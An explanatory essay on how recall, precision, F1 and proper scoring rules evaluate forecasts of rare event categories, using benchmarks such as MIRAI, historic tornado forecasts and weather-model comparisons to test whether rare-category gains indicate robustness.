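# Recall and F1 on Rare Event Categories: What They Show About a Forecasting Model's Robustness

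## Forecasting events by category and scoring the forecasts

Event forecasting means predicting whether an event of a given kind, such as a war, a protest, a cyberattack or an earthquake, will happen in a given place and period. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical model or a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. Researchers who test forecasting models often sort events into categories and score each one separately, because a single overall score mostly reflects the common events. When a new model does better on the uncommon categories, some readers take the gain as a sign of robustness, meaning that the model will perform as well when a specified condition changes, such as the period, the region or the frequency of the event. How strongly the gain supports that conclusion depends on how the scores work.

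### From a forecast to a row in a table

Scoring a forecast requires a question precise enough to have an agreed answer. "Will relations between Australia and China improve?" is too vague, but "Will an Australian official visit China on 3 November?" is precise enough if there is a rule for what counts as a visit. Each precise question becomes a row in a table, with the model's answer in one column and the outcome in the next.

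*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu et al., 2024) is a benchmark (a standard test) of this kind for relations between countries. Each query gives a date, an acting country and a target country, and the model has to list everything the first country will do towards the second on that day. Before answering, the model can search a database of events and news articles from before that date. The outcomes come from GDELT, a public database whose software extracts events from the world's news every 15 minutes.

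The answers are codes from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme for classifying what one political actor does to another. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) lists 20 top-level categories, from 01 (make public statement) to 20 (use unconventional mass violence), and divides each into finer ones. Category 17 (coerce) contains 172 (impose administrative sanctions), which contains 1723 (impose curfew). The boundaries between categories are coding decisions. For example, coders assign a politician's gloomy remark to 012 (pessimistic comment) only if the pessimism is explicit, and otherwise use 010 (unspecified statement).

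MIRAI uses the two- and three-digit codes but not the four-digit ones, where GDELT's software makes more errors. Its test set has 705 queries from November 2023. Ye and colleagues kept an event only if it had at least 100 news mentions that day and they had downloaded at least five articles about it. That left 2,136 events, or about three correct codes per query.

One of their worked examples concerns what Australia would do towards China on 3 November 2023, shortly before a visit by the Australian prime minister. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, predicted six codes: 036 (express intent to meet or negotiate), 040 (consult, not specified), 042 (make a visit), 043 (host a visit), 046 (engage in negotiation) and 061 (cooperate economically). The record for that day held three: 036, 042 and 172 (administrative sanctions). The agent got two codes right, predicted four that did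 not occur and missed one. Its answer amounts to a yes/no forecast for each category, with a yes for six codes and a no for the rest.

The scores depend on how broad the categories are. A second GPT-4o agent, which could write longer programs to search the database, predicted the same six codes plus 031 (express intent to engage in material cooperation) and 173 (arrest or detain). Both additions were wrong, so it did worse than the first agent on three-digit codes. But 173 is in the same two-digit category, 17, as the true code 172, so the second agent found all three true two-digit categories, while the first missed one.

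*Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) uses a narrower format, in which the model reads a series of past events and picks the single most likely relation for a new one from a list of candidates. A later version of *MIRAI* keeps the open list of codes but can rebuild its test set from recent news, so it can test a new model on events that happened after the model's training data ends.

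### Class imbalance and accuracy

Between January 2023 and the day before that query, MIRAI's database recorded 167 Australian actions towards China under 29 codes. The six most common codes covered 118 of those actions, and the first agent predicted exactly those six codes. Thirteen codes had appeared only once each, including 172, the missed code. Code 042, the visit, had appeared 32 times.

Statisticians use the term class imbalance when some outcomes have many more cases than others. An event's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of forecast occasions on which it occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) sets its own cut-offs, calling an event extremely rare at a base rate of up to 1%, very rare from 1% to 5% and moderately rare from 5% to 10%.

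Accuracy, the most obvious score, is misleading when categories are imbalanced. It is the share of all forecasts that turned out right, so if an event happens on 1% of occasions, a model that never predicts it is 99% accurate.

Meteorologists encountered this problem in the 1880s. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Tornadoes also occurred on 23 occasions when he had predicted none. Because the remaining 2,680 forecasts were correct predictions of no tornado, his accuracy was 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time,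 without studying any weather records, would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert said the fallacy was to assume that predicting a tornado and predicting none were equally difficult.

Finley acknowledged a weakness in his record of whether tornadoes occurred. He counted a tornado only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast hours, and his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. MIRAI similarly depends on what the news reports.

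### Hits, misses and false alarms

Answering Gilbert's objection requires scores that keep the rare event separate from the many occasions when no event occurred. These scores are computed from a confusion table, which sorts the forecasts for one category into four groups. Hits, or true positives (TP), are predicted events that occurred. Misses, or false negatives (FN), are events that occurred but were not predicted. False alarms, or false positives (FP), are predicted events that did not occur. Correct negatives, or true negatives (TN), are occasions when the model predicted no event and none occurred.

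In an invented example, two models, A and B, each make yes/no forecasts for one event category on the same 1,000 occasions. The event occurs on 10 of them, so there are 10 positive cases and the base rate is 1%. Model A has 6 hits and Model B has 8, and each has 14 false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (TP) | 6 | 8 |
| Misses (FN) | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms (FP) | 14 | 14 |
| Correct negatives (TN) | 976 | 976 |
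| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both models are less accurate than one that always answers no, which would score 99%.

Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of positive cases that the model predicted, TP/(TP + FN). It is 6/10 for A and 8/10 for B. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that came true, TP/(TP + FP). It is 6/20 for A and 8/22 for B. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the model predicted as positive, FP/(FP + TN). It is 14/990 for both.

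The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, which is 1 minus the precision. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives Finley a false alarm ratio of 72%, because 72 of his 100 tornado predictions failed. His false-alarm rate, which divides the same 72 by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, was 2.6%.

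F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 12/(12 + 14 + 4) = 0.40 for A and 16/(16 + 14 + 2) = 0.50 for B. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it lies closer to the smaller of precision and recall than an ordinary average would (0.45 for A), so a high recall cannot fully make up for a low precision. The formula leaves out correct negatives, so F1 avoids the fault that Gilbert found in accuracy, but its value still changes with the base rate. The same formula works for a single MIRAI answer. The first agent's answer to the Australia–China query had two hits, four false alarms and one miss, which gives an F1 of 4/9, or 0.44.

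### Averages over several categories

A test with many categories produces an F1 score for each, and researchers usually combine these scores into one of three averages. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the category scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 is a mean that weights each category's score by its number of positive cases. To get micro-F1, researchers add up the hits, false alarms and misses across all categories and apply the F1 formula once to the totals.

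The running example has two categories if "no event" counts as one. For "no event", model A has 976 hits, 4 false alarms (the events it failed to predict) and 14 misses, which gives an F1 of 0.991. Model B's F1 is 0.992.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.051 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.002 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.002 |

Micro-F1 equals accuracy here, as it does whenever each forecast names one category and one category is correct, as in the candidate-list format, because every wrong answer is a false alarm for one category and a miss for another. B's advantage is about 25 times as large under the macro average as under the other two, because the rare category has half the weight in the macro average and 1% in the weighted one.

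A test can also average scores over queries instead of categories, as MIRAI appears to do. The best agent in its main experiment, running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a precision of 47.6%, a recall of 58.3% and an F1 of 44.2% on two-digit codes. A single F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. This F1 is, so it must be an average of many separate F1 scores. In such an average, a code's weight depends roughly on how often it appears in the queries and answers, so rare codes have little influence. Ye and colleagues therefore also broke the scores down by broad type of event. All the models they tested did better on verbal cooperation and material conflict than on material cooperation and verbal conflict. They attribute this partly to frequency, since verbal cooperation is common and an agent can find more past cases of it, and partly to the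 tendency of material conflicts to continue between the same countries.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Many models produce a probability, such as a 30% chance of a protest tomorrow, instead of the yes-or-no forecasts discussed so far. Scoring these forecasts requires a threshold, the probability above which a forecast counts as a yes. The protest forecast is a no with a threshold of 50% and a yes with a threshold of 20%, although the model's probability is the same. Recall, precision and F1 therefore depend on both the model and the threshold. In MIRAI the threshold is implicit, because the agent is instructed to include only codes it is confident of and decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

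Two common scores, the Brier score and the log score, use the forecast probabilities directly and need no threshold. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score, in the version where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Testers average either score over all forecasts.

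The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. If the protest given a 30% chance happens, the Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If it does not, they are 0.09 and 0.36. A forecaster that believes the probability is 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by forecasting 30%. Forecasting 50% or 10% instead would raise the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

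Comparisons between language models and human forecasters often use the Brier score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites one on 177 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. After a statistical correction of its probabilities, the model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. According to the review, such retrospective tests are hard to trust anyway, because information about the outcome can leak into them.

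Category scores for events are mostly recall and F1 on yes/no answers, as they are for models A and B. B's recall is 20 percentage points higher than A's and its F1 is 10 points higher, and both gaps come from two events.

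## The argument from rare-category gains to robustness

Whether B's two extra hits are evidence of robustness depends partly on what "robustness" means, and researchers use the term loosely. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) proposed a four-part definition for machine learning. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's recall. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the base rate. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

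On this definition, "model B is robust" is an incomplete claim. A complete claim would be that B's recall on this category stays within 0.10 of 0.80 as long as the base rate is between 1% and 2%. B could meet that standard and still fail in a new region. Testing the claim requires at least two sets of forecasts made under different conditions.

Other good qualities are easy to mistake for robustness. A model with similar F1 scores on common and rare categories performs evenly across them, and a model with high recall on a rare event is sensitive to that event, but both scores describe performance only under the conditions of the test. High average skill does not guarantee robustness either. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because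 staff took them in poor lighting. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* makes the related criticism that researchers mostly measure robustness with ordinary performance scores such as accuracy and have no theoretical justification for doing so.

### The five premises

To get from B's higher score to B's robustness, a reader needs five premises:

1. B scores higher than A on a rare category.
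2. The difference is not due to chance.
3. A higher score means better forecasts of that category.
4. That category is representative of rare categories in general.
5. Skill on rare categories shows that a model's performance will hold when conditions change.

Premise 1 is true by construction in the running example. Premise 2 is doubtful when the lead is two hits out of ten. Premise 3 can fail because recall and F1 depend on the threshold. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares models that sort political violence by type of attack. One model had a low F1 on hijackings but still ranked a true hijacking above another event 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Premise 4 can fail because rare categories differ, so a model that forecasts coups well may forecast curfews poorly.

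Even if the first four premises are true and B is better at forecasting rare events, the premises only compare two models under the same conditions. Robustness is about how one model's performance changes when conditions change, so the argument needs premise 5 to connect the comparison to robustness.

### Why the inference is attractive

Premise 5 is plausible because a model can do well on common categories by predicting whatever has usually happened. The first GPT-4o agent in the Australia–China example did this and missed the rare sanctions code.

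Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TKGB*, measured how well a forecaster can do using frequency alone. Their benchmark consists of dated facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as one country hosting a visit by another. In the standard task, the model sees the subject, the relation and the date, and ranks candidates for the object. Their baseline only counts which objects have appeared most often with that subject and relation, and uses no information about time. On average across existing datasets, it ranked the right object in its top ten 81% as often as the leading models did. On GDELT data, the figure was 87%.

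Trained models benefit from the same repetition. On ICEWS14, an older dataset of political events, a rule-based model called TLogic ranked the right answer in its top ten for 98% of queries where that answer had occurred before and the history contained ten or fewer candidates. On the remaining queries, it did so 46% of the time. In *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, nine large language models rarely outscored simple rules such as "pick the most frequent relation" or "pick the most recent one".

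Frequency helps much less with rare cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested models on facts whose object was not among the subject's most frequent past partners. The counting baseline had the right answer in its top ten for only 3.5% to 8% of these facts, depending on the dataset, so a model that does well on them must be using something besides frequency. Frequencies also change over time, and the performance of a model that relies on them less should drop less when they do. This makes premise 5 plausible, at least as a tendency.

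The argument's weak point is that whatever the model uses instead of frequency may be just as specific to the period or place of the test.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose the rare category is armed border clashes, and eight of the ten clashes in the test took place at two long-disputed crossings. Model B has learned the warning signs at those crossings and gets all eight of its hits there. This takes skill, because clashes are rare even at those crossings and B picks the right days. The next year the base rate doubles to 20 clashes in 1,000 occasions, and the ten additional clashes break out along borders that used to be quiet. B again has 8 hits and 14 false alarms, but it misses 12 clashes instead of 2. Its recall falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and its F1 from 0.50 to 0.38.

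The doubling alone does not cause this. If the additional clashes had resembled the old ones, B would have had 16 hits and 4 misses. Its recall would have stayed at 0.80, and with 14 false alarms its F1 would have risen to 0.64. B's eight hits out of ten in the original test are compatible with both outcomes, so a user cannot tell from them which to expect.

Suppose that model A relies on a cruder sign, such as local reports of troop movements, which precede about six in ten clashes in any region. On data from another year and then from another continent, each with 10 clashes in 1,000 occasions, A again has 6 hits and 14 false alarms, so its F1 stays at 0.40. A is robust to these changes of period and region even though it scored lower than B on the original test. In the year when clashes doubled, A would have had 12 hits and a recall of 0.60, well above B's.

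So robustness and strong performance on rare events do not imply each other. Stability alone also does not make a model useful, since a model that never predicts a clash has a recall of zero every year.

### Rare-fact scores and performance on new events

The thought experiments don't rule out that the two qualities usually go together. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they also tested their models, without retraining them, on events from 28 August to 27 September 2026. In this test the model is given only a subject and has to predict the relations and objects. The score is recall among its first 100 predictions, which can be compared with recall on the same task in the original test period. The table averages results over the six datasets that record events by day or month. It omits three models whose recall was close to zero in the original period.

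| Method | Rare facts: right answer in top ten | Recall, original period | Recall, Aug–Sept 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CognTKE | 41% | 5.2% | 4.9% | −6% |
| INFER | 17% | 33.4% | 19.4% | −42% |
| TLogic | 12% | 2.2% | 1.8% | −19% |
| RE-GCN | 10% | 5.1% | 3.5% | −31% |
| ExE-LLM | 9% | 23.5% | 14.0% | −40% |
| G2S | 7% | 29.3% | 22.1% | −25% |
| Counting baseline | 4% | 4.2% | 3.1% | −27% |

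CognTKE was the best model on rare facts and lost the smallest share of its recall, which fits premise 5, but its recall was low to begin with. INFER came second on rare facts and lost the largest share. G2S, which uses a language model, did poorly on rare facts and ended with the highest recall on the new events. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the rare-fact score and stability is about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Seven methods are too few to establish much, and the two tasks differ, since the rare-fact task gives the model the relation. Still, choosing a model by its rare-fact score would have meant choosing CognTKE, which found about 5% of the new facts.

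CognTKE's lead on rare facts also depended on whether the datasets recorded time by day or by month. It ranked the right answer in its top ten for 64% to 69% of rare facts in the daily datasets, but for only 12.5% to 18.5% in the monthly ones.

Zhang and colleagues take the models' weak rare-fact scores as a sign of "limited robustness to long-tail interactions", meaning the many pairings that seldom occur. This use of "robustness" is legitimate if it refers to how well the models perform on rare pairings compared with common ones. However, it describes uneven performance within one period, and their test on new events is much better evidence about change over time.

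### Published claims about rare categories

Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim (2026) make a claim close to the first four premises in *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA*, published in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They studied event detection, which means finding and labelling events that a text already describes, rather than forecasting. They compared ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a much smaller set of added weights. They conclude that LoRA "enhances generalization to low-frequency event types" and substantially raises macro-F1 in nearly all their experimental setups.

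The evidence is mixed. The main dataset, MAVEN, has 168 event types in 4,480 Wikipedia documents. Of the ten models trained on it both with and without LoRA, seven had a higher macro-F1 with LoRA and three had a lower one. The largest change was a loss of 6.3 points, for T5-large.

Macro-F1 can also rise because of the common types, so the paper breaks down the gain for one model, Llama 1B, by type frequency. The 20 most frequent types gained 2.66 points on average and the 140 most frequent gained 3.02, which Al Monsur and colleagues read as a larger benefit for less frequent events. But the 140 types include the top 20. With the overlap between groups removed, types ranked 21st to 110th gained about 3.3 points, while those ranked 111th to 140th gained about 2.5, slightly less than the top 20. The breakdown leaves out the 28 rarest types. Macro-F1 over all types rose by only 2.08 points in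 the main results, so if both sets of figures come from the same runs, those 28 types must have lost about 2.6 points on average.

Al Monsur and colleagues mostly write about generalisation, which in their experiments means performance on new sentences from the same dataset. They mention robustness only in their closing remarks, where they suggest that such adaptations could help build "more robust" language systems. They did not train a model on one kind of text and test it on another, and they list using a single data split as a limitation.

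In the abstract of *Large Language Models as Event Forecasters*, Zhang and Ning (2024) present their experiments as validating the "effectiveness and robustness" of LEAF, a model that predicts which types of event will occur in a country the next day. Compared with the best earlier model, LEAF raised recall from 83% to 89% for Afghanistan, from 77% to 87% for India and from 74% to 87% for Russia. Precision hardly changed. These gains are sizeable, but they are averages across event types, so they do not show whether recall improved for rare types. Zhang and Ning also kept the version of the model with the best recall on validation data, which favours recall over other scores. They trained and tested separately for each country, so their results support the claim that the method works in three countries, but not that a model trained on one country would keep its performance in another.

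### A test with a changed condition

Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, varied how far ahead a model had to forecast. They gave language models monthly digests of news about each of the 25 pairs of warring parties that the news covered most in the second half of 2021. The models had to predict whether each conflict would be escalating, de-escalating, on a plateau or inactive. Croicu and von der Maase defined these states by smoothing the number of deaths over time and measuring the slope of the curve. They scored the forecasts on data from January 2022 to March 2023.

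The score for each state was average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A forecaster with no information gets an average precision equal to the base rate.

| Months ahead | Escalation | De-escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 6 | 0.435 | 0.409 |

At one month, escalation scored much higher than de-escalation. At six months, escalation's score was 0.17 lower and de-escalation's only 0.04 lower, so the gap had almost closed. Neither the one-month scores nor escalation's stable three-month score indicated that this would happen. Even a test under changed conditions therefore supports conclusions only about the range of changes it covers.

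Part of the one-month lead came from the base rates. Escalation made up 51% of the one-month cases and de-escalation 33%, so the model beat an uninformed forecaster by about 0.09 on escalation and 0.13 on de-escalation. If escalation was less common among the six-month cases, that would explain some of its fall. Neither state is rare, so the study does not test premise 5 directly. Croicu and von der Maase also trained a new model for each horizon, so their results show how well the method works at longer horizons, not how well a single trained model does.

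They had expected the decline, since news reports contain less information about events further in the future. Across all four states combined, the six-month models were only slightly better than a baseline that resampled each conflict's previous 12 months. The paper's conclusion that news text can predict the course of conflicts up to six months ahead therefore has much weaker support at six months than at one month.

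Longer horizons do not always reduce accuracy. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for current language-model agents, found that their Brier scores stayed roughly flat as an event approached. All the models did better on questions with 10 to 14 days left than on questions with 2 to 5 days left, and Google's Gemini did better by 0.057. But the shorter group had only 21 questions, and they may have been harder.

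## Recall, and how predicting a category more often raises it

The third premise of the argument, that a higher score means better forecasts, fails most easily for recall. Recall depends only on the occasions when the event happened, which are 10 of the 1,000 in the running example. A model's answers on the other 990 don't affect recall, however many are false alarms.

A model can raise its recall by predicting the event more often. A model that always predicts the event has a recall of 1 in every period and region. Its recall is perfectly robust by Freiesleben and Grote's definition, even though its forecasts contain no information.

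### Lowering model A's threshold

Suppose model A produces probabilities and answers yes when the probability reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold can change answers from no to yes but not from yes to no, so neither hits nor false alarms can fall. The number of positive cases stays at 10, so recall cannot fall either. Suppose that at a lower threshold A answers yes 68 times, with 8 hits and 60 false alarms.

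| | Model A | Model A, lower threshold | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 20 | 68 | 22 |
| Hits | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 14 | 60 | 14 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.4% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Model A now has the same recall as B, but its probabilities have not changed. Anyone who saw only the recall scores would think A had become as good as B.

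False alarms lower F1, which falls here from 0.40 to 0.21. But lowering the threshold can sometimes raise F1 as well as recall, because the threshold that maximises F1 for a rare event is often well below 50%.

The lower threshold added 48 yes answers, and they were better than random guesses. Two of them were hits, or 1 in 24. At the original threshold, A answered no 980 times, and 4 of those answers were misses, so changing no answers to yes at random would have produced an average of 1 hit in 245 changes. A's probabilities therefore contained useful information below the original threshold, which the lower threshold used. Whether two more hits are worth 46 more false alarms depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

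Lowering a model's threshold tends to raise recall but usually reduces precision, so precision gives a first indication of why recall rose. Zhang and Ning's forecasting model, LEAF, raised recall with hardly any change in precision, so a lower threshold alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Learned thresholds and resampling

*Addressing Mark Imbalance in Integration-free Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much thresholds can change the scores on real data. Its models predict the category and time of the next event from a sequence of past events. One of its datasets, Retweet, contains about 2 million Twitter retweets in three categories, based on how many followers the retweeting user has: fewer than the median, between the median and the 95th percentile, or above the 95th percentile. Retweets by the most-followed users are the rare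 category.

Such models normally predict whichever category has the highest probability, so they seldom predict a rare one. Liu and colleagues instead divided each category's probability by its share of the training data. Suppose a model gives a probability of 15% to a category that makes up 5% of the training data, and 55% to one that makes up 60%. The model would normally predict the second category, but the ratios are 3 and 0.92, so the division puts the first ahead. Liu and colleagues then subtracted a separate threshold from each ratio and predicted the category with the largest result. They chose each threshold to maximise that category's F1 on the training data, and left the model's probabilities unchanged throughout.

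They also tried resampling, which changes the training data instead. Oversampling repeats events from the less common categories until every category has as many training events as the most common one. Undersampling discards events until every category has as few as the rarest. Either way, all categories become equally common in the training data, so the model predicts the rare ones more often.

| Method, Retweet data | F1, rare category | Macro-F1, two frequent categories | Macro-F1, all three |
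|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.033 | 0.624 | 0.427 |
| Learned thresholds | 0.201 | 0.612 | 0.475 |
| Oversampling | 0.145 | 0.286 | 0.237 |
| Undersampling | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.228 |

The thresholds raised F1 on the rare category sixfold and lowered macro-F1 on the frequent ones by only 0.012, so the whole gain in overall macro-F1 came from the rare category. The first two rows describe the same model, but if they had carried different model names, a reader might have concluded that the second model had learned far more about rare retweets.

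Thresholds affect comparisons between models. Without them, the new model scored 0.033 on the rare category. The five older models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 0.037, four of them below the new model. When they added thresholds to one of the older models, Marked-LNM, its score on the rare category rose from 0.025 to 0.173, but its macro-F1 on the frequent categories fell from 0.620 to 0.548. With thresholds on both, the new model leads by 0.201 to 0.173 on the rare category and by 0.612 to 0.548 on the frequent ones. That is reasonable evidence that the new model is better, but its lead on the rare category is much smaller than comparing 0.201 with 0.025 would suggest.

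Resampling also raised the rare category's score, but it more than halved the score on the frequent categories. On the rare categories in Liu and colleagues' earthquake data, which cover magnitudes of 5 and above, learned thresholds had a macro-F1 of 0.034, oversampling 0.039 and undersampling 0.038. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so Liu and colleagues' statement that their method consistently outperformed resampling isn't true of these categories.

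Better thresholds help a user who needs a single answer for each event, but they are poor evidence of robustness. Both the ratios and the thresholds depend on how common each category was in the training data, so they may need resetting when category frequencies change.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Recall leaves out the occasions when the event didn't happen. People often do the same by judging forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

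Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if evaluators look only at cases in which a catastrophe occurred, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and a careful forecaster can look worse than a reckless one.

They demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, which had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise accounted for two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster used the predictable part as its forecast. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecast 0. The "extremist" forecast the predictable part plus 2.5.

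| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but it scores best on the highest 5% of outcomes because that score excludes its large errors on ordinary occasions. Those outcomes average about 2.1, of which only about 0.7 is predictable and the rest is noise. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low, while the extremist forecasts about 3.2 and is only 1.1 too high.

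The same thing happens with yes/no forecasts. Suppose each forecaster predicts an extreme outcome whenever it gives one a probability above 50%. The perfect forecaster is rarely that confident, so its recall would be about 3%. The extremist's recall would be almost 100%, but it would also raise a false alarm on about 93% of the occasions when no extreme outcome occurs.

The problem is more serious when events are harder to predict. When Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too. They give economic and earthquake forecasting as examples of fields where predictability is low and the problem is likely to matter.

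### Why counting only the events distorts a score

A proper scoring rule stops being proper if evaluators apply it only when the event occurs. The forecaster in the earlier example believes that a protest has a 30% chance. If the Brier score counts only when there is a protest, a forecast of probability p has an expected score of 0.3 × (p − 1)². The honest forecast of 30% gives 0.147, while a forecast of 100% gives 0, the best possible score, whatever the forecaster believes.

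Giving the events more weight without ignoring the non-events has a milder version of this effect. If a case counts w times as much when the event occurs, a forecaster that believes the probability is q gets the best expected score by forecasting

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 10, the forecaster who believes the chance is 30% should report 81%, and one who believes it is 1% should report 9%. Lerch and colleagues give the general form of this result, which holds for any proper scoring rule.

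### Weighted scores that remain proper

The remedy is to score every occasion but focus on the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. For quantities such as inflation or temperature, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To calculate it, testers pick a level, such as inflation of 1%, and compute the Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that level. They do this for every possible level and integrate the results.

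The threshold-weighted version includes only the levels of interest, such as inflation above 0.98%. It still penalizes false alarms, because a forecaster who gave high inflation a large probability gets a worse score if inflation stays low. The score remains proper because the weights depend on the level, not the outcome. Lower scores are better, and in the simulation the scores for the highest 5% of values were 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

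Lerch and colleagues also tested the idea on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation for the 106 quarters from early 1985 to mid-2011. One model predicted each variable from its own recent values using fixed relationships. A more flexible version let the relationships and the amount of uncertainty change over time. Quarters counted as extreme if growth was below 0.1% or inflation was above 0.98%, and each threshold picked out about 10% of the quarters. The table gives the scores for forecasts one quarter ahead.

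| Variable and model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Growth, flexible | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Inflation, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Inflation, flexible | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |

The flexible model is better over all quarters and on the weighted score, but worse on the extreme quarters alone. Scoring only the extreme quarters also made inflation look easier to predict four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. The fixed model scored 0.157 at four quarters and 0.214 at one.

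This is weaker evidence than the simulation. Each set of extreme quarters has only about 11 cases, and the reversal for growth at one quarter is tiny. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real quarters either, so the flexible model might have had a weakness in some of them. But the theory does predict reversals of this kind.

Weighted scores do not make up for a shortage of extreme events. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary proper scores at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. If no outcome in the test exceeds the chosen level, the forecaster who gave such outcomes the lower probability gets the better weighted score.

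Allen, Bhend and colleagues point out in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that testers who care only about whether an event occurs can use a simpler measure, the ordinary Brier score for that event on all occasions. They need the weighted scores when the event's severity matters too.

### A current case from weather forecasting

Studies disagree about whether AI weather models are worse than physics-based ones at predicting extremes, partly because of how they score the forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they scored only the occasions when a record was broken, the physics-based model tended to do best. When they used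 weighted scores on all occasions, the AI models generally did better.

The AI models predicted records too rarely, so misses dominated their scores, while the physics-based model predicted records more often and false alarms dominated its score. These differences came mainly from miscalibration, meaning forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, and much less from how well the models distinguished one occasion from another. The difference between model A's results at its two thresholds is similar.

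Weighted scores can also penalise misses and false alarms unequally. One score that Biegert and colleagues used, a threshold-weighted squared error, gives a penalty of 1 when the forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature ends up one degree above it, but a penalty of 3 when the two are reversed. The score therefore favours cautious forecasts, which helps AI models trained to minimise squared error.

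Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, dealt with this by applying the same statistical correction to every model before calculating a weighted score. The AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. But the correction also removes errors that users of the raw forecasts would face, and it draws on the same outcomes used for scoring, so the results show how good the forecasts could be after correction. *Beyond the record* (2026) argues for checking whether a forecast gives a record-breaking outcome a meaningful probability, even if the forecast's average stays within the historical range.

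### When misses cost more than false alarms

Defenders of recall can reply that misses and false alarms are not equally bad. Failing to warn of a massacre may be far worse than sending observers to a quiet town. When it is, a forecaster should accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, and a low F1 may be acceptable.

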